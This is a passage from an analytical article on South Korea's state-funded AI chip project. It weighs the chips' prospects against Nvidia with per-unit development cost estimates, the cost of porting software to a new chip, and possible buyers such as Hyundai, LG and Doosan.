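- Analog Plus showed a police helmet that spots traffic violations, using a Telechips NPU. The helmet is on trial in Busan and due for sale in mid-2027.
- P&C Solution is developing glasses that overlay information on the wearer's view, using DeepX's DX-M1. It hopes to sell a version to military commanders.
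- Rhinos showed a commercial robot vacuum with an NPU from DeeperI. It recognises obstacles that laser sensors often miss, such as advertising banners, and was due for release in December 2026.

These products show that Korean NPUs can do useful work outside a laboratory. But the products will probably sell in the hundreds or thousands, and none comes from a manufacturer as large as LG or Hyundai.

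### What the buyer companies use now

Hyundai already works closely with Nvidia. Its first Level 2+ cars with Nvidia's driving computer are due in 2028, two years before the Korean chip. In October 2025 the companies announced plans for an AI data centre with 50,000 Nvidia GPUs, which Hyundai intends to use for cars, factories and robots. Boston Dynamics, Hyundai's American robot maker, was one of the first companies to use Nvidia's Jetson Thor, in its Atlas humanoid.

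Hyundai could use an Nvidia data centre and still put Korean chips in its cars. Tesla trains its driving models on Nvidia GPUs and runs them in the car on its own chips. The 2028 cars are a bigger obstacle, because any that Hyundai designs around Nvidia could stay with Nvidia until the mid-2030s. Carmakers typically sell a model for six or seven years and avoid replacing its main computer halfway through, since they would have to repeat much of the testing. The Korean chip's best chance is therefore in models that Hyundai launches after 2030, especially those with Atria AI.

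Hyundai could benefit from the chip even if it buys very few, because a working alternative would help it negotiate with Nvidia. For example, a discount of $50 per car on 220,000 cars a year would save Hyundai $11 million annually, though none of that money would go to LX Semicon or HyperAccel.

Hyundai has already chosen a Korean partner for small robots. In January 2026 its Robotics Lab said that a chip it had developed with DeepX was ready for mass production. The chip uses less than 5 watts and is meant for robots that make deliveries or recognise visitors. So far, Hyundai has chosen Nvidia for its humanoid and a Korean chip for robots that can run on a chip using a few watts, which matches the pattern in the wider market.

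LG bases its own robot AI model on Nvidia's GR00T and relies on Microsoft for its home hub's new voice agent. GR00T does not have to run on Nvidia's Jetson, but Nvidia optimises it for its own hardware. Mobilint would have to make LG's version run well on Mobilint's NPU, and repeat some of that work whenever LG changed the model.

Less is public about Doosan Robotics' suppliers. A robot arm can do repetitive work without an AI computer, so Doosan probably has less software to move to a new chip than a humanoid maker does. This could make Doosan an easier customer to win, but the company could also decide that most of its arms don't need an NPU.

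### Why software ties customers to a supplier

A robot maker typically starts using Nvidia's tools long before it orders a chip for its product. Its engineers train a model on Nvidia GPUs, simulate the robot's movements in Nvidia's Isaac software, and then load the finished model onto an Nvidia Jetson computer. In August 2025 Nvidia said that more than 2 million developers were using its robotics software, so new employees may already know it and engineers can often find solutions to problems online.

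Moving the finished model to a Korean NPU takes several steps:

1. A compiler translates the model into instructions for the new chip, and engineers work around any operations that the NPU can't do.
2. The engineers round the parameters to the precision that the NPU uses, then check that the robot still recognises objects as well as before.
3. They rewrite any other code made for Nvidia's hardware, such as the program that prepares camera images.
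4. They connect the NPU to the operating system through a driver, and adjust the runtime, the software that decides which task the chip does next.
5. They repeat the robot's safety and performance tests, because even small changes in timing can affect how it moves.

If this keeps 20 engineers busy for nine months at 120 million won a year each, it costs

20 × 0.75 × 120 million = 1.8 billion won.

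A software cost of 1.8 billion won comes to 180,000 won ($118) per robot when spread over 10,000 robots, so a customer would still lose money by choosing a Korean chip that is $100 cheaper than an Nvidia Jetson. Spread over 3 million appliances, the same cost is only 600 won each. Software therefore protects Nvidia best in markets where few products share the same chip.

Chip designers can reduce these costs with better tools. 박 (2026), in *AI 반도체 '검증의 계곡' 넘으려면…"첫 고객·양산 지원 필요"*, reports that Kim Yong-seok told a forum in Busan in July 2026 that drivers, compilers and runtimes help determine whether a chip gets into a real product. According to a separate interview in 장 (2026), *"국산 AI칩 생태계 구축에 수요·공급·대학 모두 힘 모아야"*, product makers have to stop relying on foreign chips for quick results, and fabless companies have to provide the software that makes their chips usable.

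The project pays for some of this work. Besides the chips, its teams are to develop software kits, system software and ways to shrink AI models, 권 reports. That could help substantially with the second and fourth steps, which are much the same for many customers. The project could also pay Mobilint and HyperAccel to support the models that LG and Hyundai use most, before either buyer has to commit to the chip.

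State money can't build a developer community like Nvidia's in four years, especially when the work is split between Mobilint's NPU and HyperAccel's. The chips' software will also need updates long after the project ends in 2030, particularly in cars. If the chips sell badly, their designers will have little money for updates, which would give buyers another reason to stay with Nvidia.

### How many chips it takes

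At the project's average of 80 billion won per output, development adds

80 billion ÷ 100,000 = 800,000 won ($520)

to each of 100,000 chips, but only 16,000 won ($10) to each of 5 million. The customer must pay for manufacturing on top of this.

The next table applies the same 80 billion won to each market. Hyundai's luxury brand Genesis sells about 220,000 cars a year, and Hyundai and Kia together sold about 7.27 million in 2025. The appliance figure assumes a million units a year for five years, with the yearly figure close to the DQ-C's volume in 2025. Doosan could make about 2,200 arms a year when it went public in 2023, and the market-research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025.

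| Where the chip goes | Number of chips | Development cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Every Hyundai and Kia car for five years | 36 million | 2,200 won |
| LG appliances for five years | 5 million | 16,000 won |
| Every Genesis for five years | 1.1 million | 73,000 won |
| Doosan arms for five years at the 2023 capacity | 11,000 | 7.3 million won |
| Every humanoid shipped in 2025 | 13,000 | 6.2 million won |

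If the chip went only into Genesis cars, its development would cost about $48 per car, nearly as much as Mobileye charges for a finished product. Hyundai could justify that for a much faster chip, but the cost per car would fall greatly if Kia and cheaper Hyundai models used it too. The $48 figure assumes a development budget of 80 billion won, which is probably too little for the car chip, so the real cost per car would be higher.

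Korean chips seem most likely to compete in appliances, especially since LG's three chips have much smaller budgets than the average. State funding of about 30 billion won per chip design would come to 6,000 won, or $4, per appliance if spread over 5 million appliances, though the premium chip is unlikely to be used in that many.

Humanoid robots look like the worst market for recovering the cost of developing a Korean chip. Even if LG's chip went into every humanoid sold in the world in 2025, its share of development costs would be about $4,000 per robot, more than the launch price of a whole Jetson Thor module. But the market may grow very quickly. If it reached a million robots a year and the government achieved its goal of a 20% share, the development cost would be 400,000 won ($260) for each of the 200,000 Korean robots. Nvidia has less need to wait for that growth, because Thor uses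 the same generation of GPU technology as its data-centre products.

Three kinds of robot share Mobilint's NPU, which spreads some of the cost, but the company will probably also have to sell the technology in servers or cameras.

The drone chip may be too expensive for the drones it is meant for. 권 describes it as a chip for expendable military drones, which suggests large numbers and low prices. South Korea's 2026 defence budget proposal included about 20.5 billion won for some 11,000 small training drones, or 1.9 million won each. Even spread over 50,000 drones, the 95.3 billion won spent on KAI's chip effort would add 1.9 million won to each, as much as a whole training drone. "Expendable" may instead refer to larger aircraft that fly with crewed fighters and that the air force can accept losing. KAI is developing such aircraft, and the chip would be a small part of their price.

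All of these figures overstate the cost of the chips, because the project's budget also covers modules and software. Some of that software could work on the next generation of chips. The subsidy also lowers what customers have to pay, since companies contribute only 36% of the budget. They would need to recover about 29 billion won per output, which cuts the figure for Genesis from 73,000 won to 26,000. But a successor chip in the early 2030s might get no subsidy, and buyers would then have to pay its full cost.

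### Will anyone order them?

When the ministry set the smaller budget in June 2026, Wang and TechNews reported doubts in the industry about the chips' commercial future. 권 writes that companies were watching whether the project would solve the long-standing shortage of customers.

The minister replied by promising help beyond research and development. The ministry also argues that buyers are more likely to use a chip if they specify it from the beginning. Government help and early buyer involvement should both improve the chips' chances, but neither lowers the cost of a chip that sells 10,000 units.

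At the Busan forum, chip companies also called for public bodies to be the first buyers of Korean AI chips, and for the government to judge its programmes by customers, production and sales instead of papers and patents, 박 reports. Speakers at a National Assembly forum the same month asked for large trials in robots, drones and factories, according to 안 (2026), in *피지컬 AI 뜨자 판 커진 AI칩…"K-AP 사업 육성해야" [현장]*. One speaker wanted South Korea to develop its own equivalents of Qualcomm, MediaTek and Ambarella, which all sell complete SoCs.

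Public orders would help a designer prove that its chip works, but few would be large enough to pay for the chip's development. South Korea has about 130,000 police officers. If the state bought each officer a smart helmet with a chip that cost 80 billion won to develop, development alone would cost about 615,000 won per helmet. The designer would still need a customer like LG or Hyundai to bring the price down.
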